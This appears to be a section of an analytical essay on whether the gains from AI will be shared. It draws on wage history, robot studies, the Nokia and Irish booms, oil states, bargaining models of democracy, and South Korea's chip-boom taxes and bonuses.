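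The dates only partly support this argument. Most urban working men got the vote in 1867, and unions gained full legal status in 1871. On Allen's figures, real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860. Between 1860 and 1900 they grew by 1.61% a year, while output per worker grew by only 1.03%. Reform and unions may well have caused some of that acceleration, but so may the build-up of capital, and we can't separate their effects using British history alone.

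Prussia industrialised with weaker protection for workers. It banned most workers' associations until 1869, and collective wage agreements remained uncommon until around 1900. Becker and Hornung (2025), in *Industrialization and the Return to Labor*, collected the daily wages of unskilled forestry workers in 667 places between 1800 and 1879. Proximity to coal made no difference to pay until the middle of the century. Industry then grew rapidly, and wages within 30 kilometres of a coal deposit rose by about 11% relative to wages further away. Becker and Hornung attribute this rise to steam engines and the growing demand for unskilled labour.

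French workers could not legally strike until 1864 or form unions until 1884. Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf (2023), in *The Effect of Mechanisation on Labour*, compared 2,614 local industries in the censuses of the 1840s and 1860s. To separate the effect of steam from the other advantages of places that adopted it, they used each district's distance from coal and from the mining town where French steam technology first spread. Men's wages grew by 20% more, and employment by 122% more, in industries that adopted steam than in those that did not. Labour's share of revenue did not differ significantly between the two groups.

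Both studies show that pay could rise without stronger unions where employers wanted more workers, which weakens the claim that reform was necessary for higher wages. This also supports the break view, because expanding factories in all three countries needed workers. Both studies compare places under the same national laws, so they can't show what stronger unions would have added to pay.

The Financial Times columnist O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, doubts that we can learn much about AI from these wage records, since early industrial Britain had no universal suffrage, legal unions or modern welfare state. Those differences are a good reason not to expect another fifty-year pause. A modern weaver could claim unemployment benefit and vote against the government, although neither would restore the demand for weavers.

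### Top incomes since 1980

Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that a second long period of flat average real wages began in Britain and the United States in the 1970s. Wage inequality rose in both periods. By the second, many rich countries had unions and welfare states, and all of them could buy the same computers and Chinese goods.

*The Top 1 Percent in International and Historical Perspective* (Alvaredo, Atkinson and colleagues, 2013) reports that the share of income going to the top 1% more than doubled in the United States over thirty years. It also rose sharply in other English-speaking countries, but much less in Japan, France and Germany. Part of the increase came from very high salaries, according to Atkinson, Piketty and Saez (2011), so the people who gained were often executives as well as owners.

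Technology alone can't explain a difference between countries that all had it, and tax policy is one possible explanation. In *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2014) consider three ways a lower top tax rate could raise the incomes that top earners report. Top earners might work more, stop hiding income from the tax office, or bargain harder for pay because they keep more of each raise. If they bargain harder, their gain comes from shareholders or colleagues, and the economy doesn't grow.

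The explanation matters for how high the tax should be. If the aim is to help everyone below the top and avoidance is negligible, the best top rate is

τ = (1 + a × b) ÷ (1 + a × e)

where e measures how strongly top incomes respond when people keep more of each extra dollar, b is the part of that response due to bargaining, and a describes how unequal incomes are among the rich (about 1.5 in the United States). Piketty and colleagues estimate e at about 0.5. At that value, cutting the top rate from 70% to 40%, which doubles what a top earner keeps, would raise top incomes by about 41%. If the whole response is extra work, b is 0 and the best rate is 57%. If bargaining accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5, the best rate is 83%, because much of the pay that the tax discourages would have come out of somebody else's income.

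The evidence for bargaining is suggestive. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* compares 18 OECD countries. Those that cut their top tax rates most since 1975 also had the largest increases in the top 1%'s share of income, but their economies did not grow faster. American chief executives were also more likely to receive raises for good luck, such as a rise in profits they had not caused, when top tax rates were low.

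The causation could partly run the other way, since people who are getting richer can pay for campaigns to lower their taxes. The English-speaking countries are also not independent cases, because they copied one another's policies and share a market for executives. Even the American rise is disputed. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter (2024), who treat unreported income and government benefits differently, found a much smaller increase before tax and almost none after it. Top tax rates also explained only a little of the pre-tax gap that Blanchet and colleagues measured between Europe and the United States.

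Still, this is some of the better evidence for the continuity view. Countries with the same technology but different policies had different shares of income going to the top for more than thirty years. But the policies affected how firms divided pay, so the result may be less useful if AI developers employ few people and pay most of their profits to shareholders.

Trade with China shows that industrial structure can matter as much as policy. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American districts that competed with Chinese imports lost jobs and wages. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Jens Suedekum found that trade with China and eastern Europe preserved about 440,000 jobs on balance. Those countries bought a lot of German cars and machinery, for reasons that had little to do with German welfare policy.

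### Robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots allow a closer comparison because researchers studied them in both countries with nearly the same method. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and measured each one's exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007. Exposure depends on what a place makes:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots that the industry added per 1,000 workers)

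Suppose carmakers employ 20% of a town's workers and the industry adds 10 robots per 1,000 workers, while the town's other industries add none. The town's exposure is then 2 robots per 1,000 workers. How well a local factory is doing could affect how many robots it buys, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American adoption from robot adoption in the same industries in several European countries.

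For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, the share of adults with a job fell by about 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by about 0.77%, compared with less exposed places. A town with two extra robots per 1,000 workers would therefore lose about 0.8 points of employment and 1.5% of wages. After allowing for cheaper goods and trade between regions, the national losses were smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%. The national employment loss came to about 400,000 jobs.

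Germany had roughly 7.6 robots per 1,000 workers in 2014, compared with 1.6 in the United States. Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner (2021) studied 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014 and found no loss of total employment. In an earlier version, they estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or 275,000 in all, and that new service jobs offset these losses.

They also followed individual workers through social security records. Employees in exposed industries were more likely than other workers to stay with their employer, often in a different job. The losses fell on young people, because factories hired fewer of them. Many responded by going to university instead of starting an apprenticeship.

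German institutions are an obvious explanation. Works councils, which give employees a say in workplace decisions, can delay dismissals and press for retraining, and unions may accept lower pay in return for secure jobs. The earlier version of the study did find lower earnings for many machine operators and higher earnings for managers. It also found that robots raised productivity more than wages, which reduced labour's share of income.

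But the study compares districts that share most of their labour law, so it can't measure what that law contributed. Germany also makes many of its own robots, and its car industry was winning customers abroad while American carmakers were losing them. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries with very different labour laws and found no significant effect of robots on total hours worked. That makes the American losses look less like the normal result of weak labour institutions.

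Institutions seem to better explain which German workers lost out than how much workers as a whole received. A works council could protect a 50-year-old welder because the plant still had other work to offer.

### Nokia and Finland

Some small countries have had booms that depended on a few firms, as an AI boom might. At its peak in 2000, the phone maker Nokia produced about 4% of Finland's GDP. It accounted for roughly a quarter of the country's growth between 1998 and 2007 and, in its best years, paid more than a fifth of all Finnish corporate tax. But it directly employed only about 1% of the workforce.

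Most of the rise in Nokia's share price went to foreign shareholders, largely beyond the reach of Finnish institutions, although the continuity view would predict that Finland shared the boom widely because it had strong unions, high taxes and generous benefits. Foreigners owned about 90% of Nokia's shares in 2000, when the company was worth around €300 billion. Finland could still tax the profits that Nokia reported there and the pay of its staff, including their stock options.

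Inequality also rose within Finland. The Gini coefficient for disposable income went from about 0.22 in 1995 to 0.27 in 2000, one of the fastest increases in any rich country. The economists Marja Riihelä, Risto Sullström and Matti Tuomala attribute the rise largely to capital income, which Finland had begun to tax at a low flat rate in 1993. Nokia contributed only part of the rise, and nobody has cleanly separated its share. Finland still ended the boom more equal than most of the OECD. A forecaster would have got Finland's ranking about right but missed how much inequality rose.

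Finland's government used some of the revenue to reduce its debt, which fell from over 55% of GDP in the mid-1990s to about 33% in 2008. Customers then switched from Nokia's phones to the iPhone and Android phones. Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013 for €5.4 billion, and Microsoft soon closed most of the Finnish operations. Unemployment benefits and public services softened the impact, and the Gini coefficient stayed at roughly its earlier level. Finland's welfare state seems to have shared the losses better than the gains, perhaps because it was designed for people who lose their wages.

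### Ireland's tax windfall

A 12.5% corporate tax rate and access to the European market attracted foreign companies to Ireland. The largest have paid 15% since 2024. American technology and drug companies moved valuable patents and software rights to their Irish subsidiaries, especially after 2014, and booked the resulting profits there. Corporate tax revenue rose from €4.6 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding back taxes that a European court ordered Apple to pay. The 2024 figure is around €5,200 per resident and more than a quarter of the government's tax receipts, excluding social insurance.

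Ranking countries by their tax rates or social spending would not have identified Ireland as a country that would gain. Ireland taxes an enormous base of corporate profits at a low rate. Other governments could reasonably claim much of that base, since the companies earned part of those profits from customers and research elsewhere. Foreign firms also brought well-paid jobs, which make up about one in nine jobs in the country. Irish GDP per person is roughly twice the EU average, but residents' consumption, including public services, is only close to the average.

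Ten corporate groups pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog, estimates that just three pay over 40%, and the press generally names them as Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly. Ireland could therefore lose billions of euros in revenue in a single year if one of these companies moved a patent to another country or the United States changed its tax law.

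In 2024 the Irish parliament created two funds to save part of the windfall. The Future Ireland Fund receives 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035, initially just over €4 billion, and is meant to help pay for an ageing population from the 2040s. A smaller fund for infrastructure, climate and nature receives €2 billion a year until it reaches €14 billion, partly so that the government can keep building during a recession. Ministers have spent much of the rest on public services, investment and one-off payments to households. The council has warned repeatedly that the budget would be in deficit without the excess corporate tax.

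From 2001 Ireland put 1% of national income a year into a pension reserve fund. The fund's founding law ruled out withdrawals before 2025, but after the country's banks collapsed in 2008, parliament amended the law and the government spent about €20 billion of the fund on rescuing them.

### Gains that did not depend on workers

In these booms, institutions made the clearest difference where firms still needed workers. They influenced how companies divided pay between executives and other staff, and whether German plants retrained or dismissed older workers. Allen's explanation for higher Victorian wages also applies only where firms need workers. He argues that more capital raised pay because each new machine needed someone to run it. In an 1821 letter quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, the economist David Ricardo reasoned that if machines could do all of labour's work, there would be no demand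 for labour.

The Irish result would carry over to AI most directly, because a tax on profits brings in the same money whether people or machines produced them. The Finnish result about ownership would carry over just as directly, since Nokia's foreign shareholders would have gained just as much from a factory without staff. A forecaster relying on these two cases would ask where AI developers will book their profits and who will own their shares. On that basis, Ireland could collect more per resident than several countries with much larger welfare states, as long as American tax law allowed it.

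## Would governments keep sharing once they no longer needed workers?

Welfare states developed in countries whose governments needed most of their people to work, pay tax and sometimes fight. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that taxes on employment still supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain in 2024. The strongest case for the break view is that AI could end this dependence.

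### Why the powerful needed people

States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy became common among them only in the last two hundred. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) suggests that industrialization explains much of this change. Landowners had resisted giving farm workers the vote because farm workers wanted the land, which is easy to divide. Factories are harder to divide and easier to move, so industrialists had less to fear from voters. They also needed workers who could read, which made tax-funded schools worth paying for. Crowded cities and mass armies also made it more dangerous to refuse reform.

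Garfinkel expects automation to undo most of this. Strikes would no longer hurt the rich, machines could put down protests, and a large class living on benefits might demand far more redistribution than workers do now. Garfinkel thinks democracy will probably recede over the next few centuries, but admits that theories about why it spread are very hard to confirm.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies look after people who bring in taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would earn nothing extra by educating children or keeping the unemployed healthy. Drago and Laine expect this problem to be worse than with oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff the army and the ministries. They suggest that it will be taking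 hold when governments depend on AI companies as heavily as Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo depend on natural resources. But Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and still shares it widely, so a government's sources of revenue can't fully explain whether it shares.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a more extreme outcome as a tail risk. A feudal lord ruled over his peasants but depended on them for food, and he also needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, whereas the owner of enough robots would need nobody. A family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would grow the family's food and clean its house. Since the family would sell nothing, the government would have no transaction to tax.

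*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies the argument to democracies. Citizens visibly influence governments through elections, but the paper suggests that governments' everyday dependence on citizens may matter more. A government can't collect taxes or keep order unless most people comply voluntarily, and it has needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schooling, which helped produce democracies two generations later.

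People who lose their jobs can still vote, however, and elected politicians need votes at least as much as tax revenue. Drago and Laine partly accept this, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. For the break view to hold in a democracy, votes would have to lose their influence over government once workers lost their bargaining power.

### What a revolt is worth

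Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), built a model that makes the bargaining argument precise. It begins with an undemocratic country in which a rich elite holds power over a poor majority. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of all income, which leaves the poor with 1 − θ. If the poor revolt they take everything, but the revolt destroys a fraction μ (mu) of output, so they end up with 1 − μ. They gain from revolting if

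1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

To prevent a revolt, the rich have to hand over just enough to make the poor indifferent:

transfer = (1 − μ) − (1 − θ) = θ − μ

The transfer is a share of the country's output, after subtracting any tax that the poor pay towards it.

| Income going to the rich (θ) | Output lost in a revolt (μ) | Poor's share with no transfer | Poor's share after a revolt | Transfer needed | Poor's final share |
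|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | None | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | None | 0.2 |

If AI raises the share of income going to the rich from 40% to 80% and changes nothing else, the rich go from conceding nothing to conceding 30% of output. A 43% tax on all income, paid back equally to everyone, would transfer this much if the rich are a tenth of the population and tax costs nothing to collect. A falling labour share therefore increases the pressure to redistribute. The transfer disappears only if a revolt also becomes much more costly, as in the last row.

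Even a successful threat leaves the poor with 50% of output, less than the 60% they used to earn. But if output has risen tenfold by the time their unassisted share falls to 20%, they can still buy more than three times as much as before. With the same growth but a 1% share, they can buy only a sixth as much.

### AI and the power to disrupt

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, μ partly represents the productive capacity that the poor could not use after a revolt, and AI could raise or lower it. Rebels who seize a conventional factory may lose its managers and engineers, while an automated factory might keep running under new owners, which would make revolt more attractive. But the original owners might be able to shut down the factory's software from another country, which would make revolt less attractive.

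Acemoglu and Robinson also use μ loosely to represent the difficulty of organising, and AI seems more likely to help governments here. They assume that every revolt succeeds. Suppose instead that revolts succeed half the time and that failed rebels end up with nothing. With θ at 0.8 and μ at 0.5, a revolt would be worth 25% of output on average, and the rich would have to concede only 5%. If revolts succeeded less than 40% of the time, the rich would not have to concede anything.

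The rich might also prefer repressing the poor to sharing with them. In Acemoglu's (2026) lecture slides on the model, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, repression costs everyone a fraction of their income. If the rich receive 80% of output, conceding 30% of output would cost them 37.5% of their income, so they would be better off with repression if it cost less than that. If they received 90%, they would accept a cost of up to 44%. Greater inequality therefore makes the rich more willing to pay for repression, as well as making the poor more willing to revolt.

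Cheap surveillance and armed drones could bring the cost of repression well below these levels. The political scientist Carles Boix expects AI to strengthen governments' ability to monitor and repress people, and there is already some evidence of this. Research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, cited by Carvalho, found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology in response to unrest and that the purchases help quell it.

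People may also have only a short time to use whatever power they have. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, argues that people join revolts after a sharp fall in their living standards and then gradually get used to being poorer. Ova uses estimates of how quickly happiness recovers after bad events to calculate that the opportunity for revolution lasts about four to nine years. The exact figures deserve little weight, but the argument implies that a slow decline in wages could be safer for a government than sudden mass unemployment, even if people ended up equally poor.

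Most workers use their power in milder ways than revolt. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get it, but Dorrell reports that they won protection against fully automated equipment. A year earlier, Hollywood writers won limits on AI in scriptwriting after a strike of nearly five months. Both groups had bargaining power because ports and studios still needed their labour. The dockworkers may have less of it when their contract expires in 2030.

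### Votes as stored power

Governments often withdraw concessions soon after the threat that prompted them ends. During the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, Richard II met rebels at Mile End, outside London, and agreed to abolish serfdom and let them rent land at fourpence an acre. He revoked these promises once the danger had passed.

Acemoglu's slides show how hard this makes it to buy off a revolt with benefits alone. Suppose the rich pay only in years when they face a threat, and that after this year they expect one in only a tenth of future years. People value income next year at 95% of income today. To be worth as much as a steady transfer of 0.3 of output, each payment would have to be

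0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 2.07

or more than twice everything the country produces. No ruler can pay that. The rich have to repress, face a revolt or give the poor the vote, which lets them keep setting taxes after the threat has gone.

If this is why democracy spread, the vote preserves the power people once had through protest and revolt. An autocracy that no longer needs workers can stop making concessions to them. To end concessions in a democracy such as Norway or the United States, someone would also have to take the vote away or make it useless.

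Fear of revolt may not have been the main reason for democracy, though, and von Knebel (2026) doubts that it was after reviewing the evidence in *Tearing at the Seams?*. Countries where more citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic, and Libya's fairly well-armed population still needed NATO air power to overthrow Gaddafi. Von Knebel gives more weight to the need for educated workers and for large armies, which also helped to justify heavy taxes on the rich. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of a major war. This explanation is no more reassuring, since AI could replace both workers and soldiers.

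A theory by Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, which Acemoglu mentions, is more encouraging. In it, elites accept a wider electorate because it leads politicians to spend less on favours for particular voters. That benefit would remain even if nobody had a job.

Fear of revolt also doesn't easily explain why some of today's democracies redistribute more than others. Ova gives 2019 Gini coefficients for the United States, Britain and Finland of 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512 before taxes and benefits, and 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273 after. Ova concludes that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent revolution. But since the three countries start with almost the same inequality, this theory requires revolt to be a much more credible threat in Finland than in America. It seems more likely that Finnish voters and unions wanted more redistribution and got it. Ova acknowledges that the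 starting figures are similar partly because of how statisticians count pensions, but the gap after taxes and benefits is real.

### Whether votes would keep their force

Rich democracies have been unusually durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. If wealth itself protects democracy, AI should make democracy safer by making countries richer. But nearly all of those countries grew rich through their people's work, so their record can't be used to separate the effect of wealth from that of needing workers.

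Oil discoveries provide a partial test. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. But von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who found that once a democracy starts becoming more autocratic, it has only about a one in five chance of avoiding a breakdown. Established democracies may be much better at preventing a move toward autocracy than at stopping one that has already started.

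The rich could also leave elections in place and influence policy in other ways. Acemoglu's slides describe a model in which a small elite spends money on lobbying and other informal influence. Giving citizens the vote increases their power, so the elite spends more. In the simplest version, the extra spending cancels the effect of the vote, and economic policy is just as likely to favour the elite as it was under dictatorship. Each member of the elite spends more when there are fewer of them and when they have more to gain. Both would be true of a handful of people who owned most of the world's AI.

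This result is theoretical, and it fails if a democracy can limit the political influence money can buy, for example through campaign finance rules or independent courts. The evidence suggests that the offset is real but incomplete. In a 2013 study, Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues found that democracies raise more tax than dictatorships, but that democracy has a much smaller effect on inequality, or none. Countries with similar voting rights could therefore distribute AI's gains very differently, depending on how much political influence their laws let owners buy.

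### People who already live without working

Trammell and Ho think the break view may be too fatalistic. They point out that essentially every developed country already pays large transfers to people whose work is worth little on the market, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. These transfers are hard to explain if governments help only those they need as workers.

Pensions are by far the largest of these transfers, at around 8% of GDP in the average OECD country, but they are also the weakest evidence that sharing would continue. Most people who pay for pensions expect to draw one, and many would otherwise have to support their own parents. Pensioners also vote in large numbers. In the 2024 American election, about three quarters of people over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25. A country full of workers who plan to retire would probably have generous pensions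 whether or not its government would keep sharing once it no longer needed those workers.

A better test is how voters treat people whose position they never expect to share. Disability benefits, at roughly 2% of GDP, are only a partial test, because any worker could have an accident. Support for people disabled from birth is a purer test, because most voters know they will never be in that position, although a child of theirs could be. The United States pays such people a federal benefit called Supplemental Security Income, which began in 1974 and rises with prices. It has lasted for half a century even though its recipients don't have much economic or political power, which counts against the harshest version of the break view. But it pays a single person just under $1,000 a month in 2026, about three quarters of the official poverty line.

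Other groups that voters don't expect to join have done worse, such as poor American families whose cash aid has been eroded by inflation and foreigners who depend on aid. Voters seem willing to support people who can't repay them, but this evidence suggests they more reliably pay enough to keep those people alive than enough to let them keep up with everyone else.

Under full automation, nearly every voter would depend on government transfers, so recipients would have a much larger majority than they do today. But the money would come from a small group of owners who didn't expect to need transfers themselves. Workers who vote for higher pensions are partly insuring themselves, and these owners would not have that reason to support transfers.

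Trammell and Ho suggest how owners might keep paying anyway. Rich people today in effect pay for the courts that punish any one of them who evades tax, and each keeps paying to avoid the same punishment. This cooperation could in principle survive without workers, or even without a government, if robot owners agreed to do business only with people who gave money to the public every year. Trammell and Ho don't recommend relying on that, because the owners could renegotiate among themselves and nobody outside the group would have any way to object.

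### The price of generosity

As output grows, helping people takes a smaller share of it. Drago and Laine give affluence as one reason states began to care more about their people, since most pre-industrial societies would have gone bankrupt trying to help all of their poor. They expect AI to strengthen this effect. If American output rose tenfold, a basic income of $15,000 would cost only 1.6% of GDP. Owners who received a tenth of all income could then pay for all of it with 16% of their income, even if no other owner contributed.

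The low cost also weakens the argument that generous countries would fall behind their rivals. Suppose a highly automated country invests half of its output and grows by 30% a year, and that growth is proportional to investment. If it diverts 1.6% of output from investment to a basic income, growth falls to about 29%. After ten years the economy is 7% smaller than it would have been, which a government could easily accept unless it was in a very close arms race. If it diverts 20% of output instead, growth falls to 18%, and after ten years the economy is 62% smaller.

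Competition would therefore put little pressure on a modest basic income but a great deal on a transfer that kept pace with the economy. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the cost, because part of the money would come from the owners' spending rather than their investment. It could also understate the cost. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI companies outbid people for land, energy and materials, food and housing could become more expensive while entertainment and advice became almost free. A benefit of $15,000 might then not cover the necessities.

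The best outcome Drago and Laine expect by default is something like a richer and much more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital cannot gain influence. Judged only by living standards, this might count as a success for the continuity view, but a forecast that the public would keep its present share of income would have been badly wrong.

### Two oil dictatorships

Some rulers who live on oil income share it generously with their citizens, as in the Gulf monarchies, and others do not. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades came to power. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person. In Oman, deaths among young children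 fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

Oman shows that a government can depend on oil rather than its people's work and still spend heavily on them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly cites Oman as a country where oil income left most citizens in abject poverty.

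Eibl and Hertog find that rulers in oil-rich countries build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, which is consistent with the bargaining argument. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a communist-backed rebellion in the south, which he defeated with foreign troops and spending on roads, schools and clinics. When protests broke out in 2011, he promised 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment for people looking for work. This is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. But public services also kept improving during the quiet decades between the two, which the model explains less well. Habit or the memory of the rebellion may have kept the government spending.

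Drago and Laine don't think fear of an uprising would keep rulers sharing once they have AI. A ruler who shares out of fear can return to repression later, and AI could let the state detect threats early and defeat an uprising with drones. If they are right, citizens' benefits would be among the hardest to predict in autocracies that have paid generously so far, because those benefits depend on a threat that technology could remove. A democracy could still have its elections and courts after that threat was gone.

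### Who controls the capital

The token tax paper concludes from the break view that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But a future government without that incentive could repeal the tax, just as Richard II could withdraw his promises. An early law helps only if it gives people something harder to take back.

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. With a universal basic income, private owners keep the capital and the state taxes them. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. Under what Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly.

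| Arrangement | Who owns the shares | How a government could stop the payments | If the company moves abroad | Say in how the company is run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private investors | Pass an ordinary law | The tax may be lost | Only through laws and regulation |
| Public fund | The state | Cut the payout or spend the fund | The fund still receives dividends | The state votes as a shareholder |
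| Individually owned capital | Each citizen | Tax or confiscate people's shares | Citizens still receive dividends | Citizens vote, if their shares carry votes |

Alaska's experience fits the middle row, since its legislators cut the dividend but left the fund intact. Taking shares from individual owners would be harder in a country with strong courts, because the law usually requires compensation for confiscated property. But share ownership is a legal right, and the government that might want to end it also runs the courts and the police. In a country where judges obey the ruler, owning shares would offer little more protection than a basic income.

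People can also lose their capital without anyone confiscating it. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of cash and sold theirs for very little, and within a few years a small number of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A scheme meant to last for generations would probably have to restrict sales, as Trammell and Ho suggest, but then people who urgently needed money, or had a better use for it, couldn't get at their own wealth.

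Owning shares in a company may not give citizens much control over it. Mark Zuckerberg holds only about 13% of Meta's shares but has around 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. If citizens received ordinary shares in a company like this, they would get part of its profits while the founder still made the decisions. A state fund with a large block of votes could give the public more influence than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote, as long as the public controls the state.

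Trammell and Ho ask why the state should choose for people when it could pay them cash and let them buy shares if they wanted the security. They give three possible reasons. People used to living on wages might save too little. A large fund can invest more cheaply and vote more effectively than an individual. And widespread ownership may protect everyone, including those who would rather spend the money, by preventing a few owners from becoming powerful enough to ignore the law. The third reason bears most directly on the break view. One person's decision to sell hardly affects the balance of power, but if most people sold, they would all depend on the remaining owners' goodwill.

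To illustrate the strongest form of control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a piece of equipment with a "kill switch" that could turn the equipment off or even destroy it. The switches would replace the strike, because citizens could use them to stop production even if they had no work to withhold.

A switch helps only if other people believe that its owner would use it. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of citizens who threaten to blow up the world unless the elite hands over all its money. The elite can safely refuse, because the citizens would rather stay poor than die. A threat to destroy the machines that produce one's own food is hard to believe for the same reason. A threat to turn them off for a week is more believable, since that would cost the owner only a week's income, as a strike costs a worker a week's pay. But a shutdown would put pressure on the elite only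 if the elite depended on those machines. A family with its own robots, land and power supply, like the one Carvalho describes, could wait until the citizens switched their machines back on.

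## How are the first windfalls from AI being shared?

The AI boom of 2025 and 2026 has made a great deal of money for chip companies and shareholders. It provides a small test of whether institutions predict who gains, because the rules in each place predate the boom. It can't yet test how governments behave once they no longer need workers, since chipmakers and AI developers still employ people they would struggle to replace.

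### South Korea's tax windfall

Two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make most of the world's memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge numbers. A forecaster in 2024 would have known that South Korea spends only 15.3% of GDP on public social programmes, that its governments have long supported industry, and that its unions mostly bargain with one company at a time. The forecaster would naturally have predicted that the treasury would collect its usual share of profits and invest much of it in industry, while employees of the successful companies did far better than everyone else.

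South Korea's treasury is collecting about what the law would suggest. Corporate tax revenue fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, when the chip market slumped. The finance ministry now expects 216.7 trillion in 2027, more than it expects from income tax (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Samsung and SK hynix alone should pay around 125 trillion won, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025 (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*).

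Forecasters expect the two companies to make operating profits of about 550 trillion won in 2026, so 125 trillion would put the capture rate at roughly 23%. That is well above the 14.5% that Nayebi assumed for the United States and close to South Korea's top corporate rate of about 25%. This estimate is rough because the forecasts date from different months and companies pay some of the tax before the year ends.

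Other taxes brought in money sooner than corporate tax. *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) reports that tax revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was 41.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier, but that corporate tax supplied only 4.4 trillion of the increase. Income tax supplied 12.2 trillion, partly because companies paid larger bonuses, and two taxes linked to share trading supplied about 15 trillion. A trading tax lets a government collect revenue from a stock market boom before companies pay tax on their profits, but people who hold on to their shares don't pay it.

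The South Korean public also shares in the gains through the national pension fund, which has held around 7% of Samsung in recent years. Samsung's market value passed $1 trillion in May 2026 (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*), so a stake of that size would be worth about $70 billion. The money will go to people who paid pension contributions, and this required no new law.

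### Bonuses at Samsung and SK hynix

In 2025 SK hynix agreed to pay its staff 10% of operating profit every year for ten years, with no ceiling. If operating profit reaches 250 trillion won in 2026, as some brokers forecast, its roughly 35,000 employees will receive an average of about 700 million won each, or around $500,000 (The Investor, *Proposed plan puts 60% of profit-sharing awards in company stock*). Union members voted down a plan to pay 60% of this in shares. Their negotiators came back in September with an even split between shares and cash (Kim 2026, *SK hynix Labor and Management Adjust Performance Bonus*).

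Samsung's employees wanted the same. Membership of their union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, nearly half of the company's domestic workforce (JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026)). They threatened an 18-day strike at a company that accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, and the government stepped in to mediate. The settlement sets aside 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for special bonuses in shares (Jin and Kim's *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (2026)). The bonuses are due only if annual profit exceeds 200 trillion won through 2028 and 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035.

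The gains are very uneven even within Samsung. Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics wage deal approved* estimates the special bonus at 630 million won for memory staff, 180 million for staff in the other chip units, and 6 million for workers who make phones and appliances. A small union of consumer electronics workers asked a court to block the deal.

Company-level bargaining was an early sign that the gains might be shared this way. The sums are large mainly because chipmaking already employs few people relative to its profit. If SK hynix's 25 trillion won bonus pool were divided among all South Koreans instead, each would get about 480,000 won, or roughly $350. The treasury recovers a good part of the pool through tax. South Korea taxes personal income above 300 million won at 40% or more, so it collects more from profit that a company pays out as large bonuses than from profit that the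 company keeps.

South Korean ministers have suggested spreading the gains further through "social solidarity wages", under which chipmakers would share excess profits with workers at their subcontractors. The labour minister cited Nordic models. But Sweden's version relied on national bargaining between unions and employers, which South Korea doesn't have. It also held down pay at the most profitable firms and raised it elsewhere.

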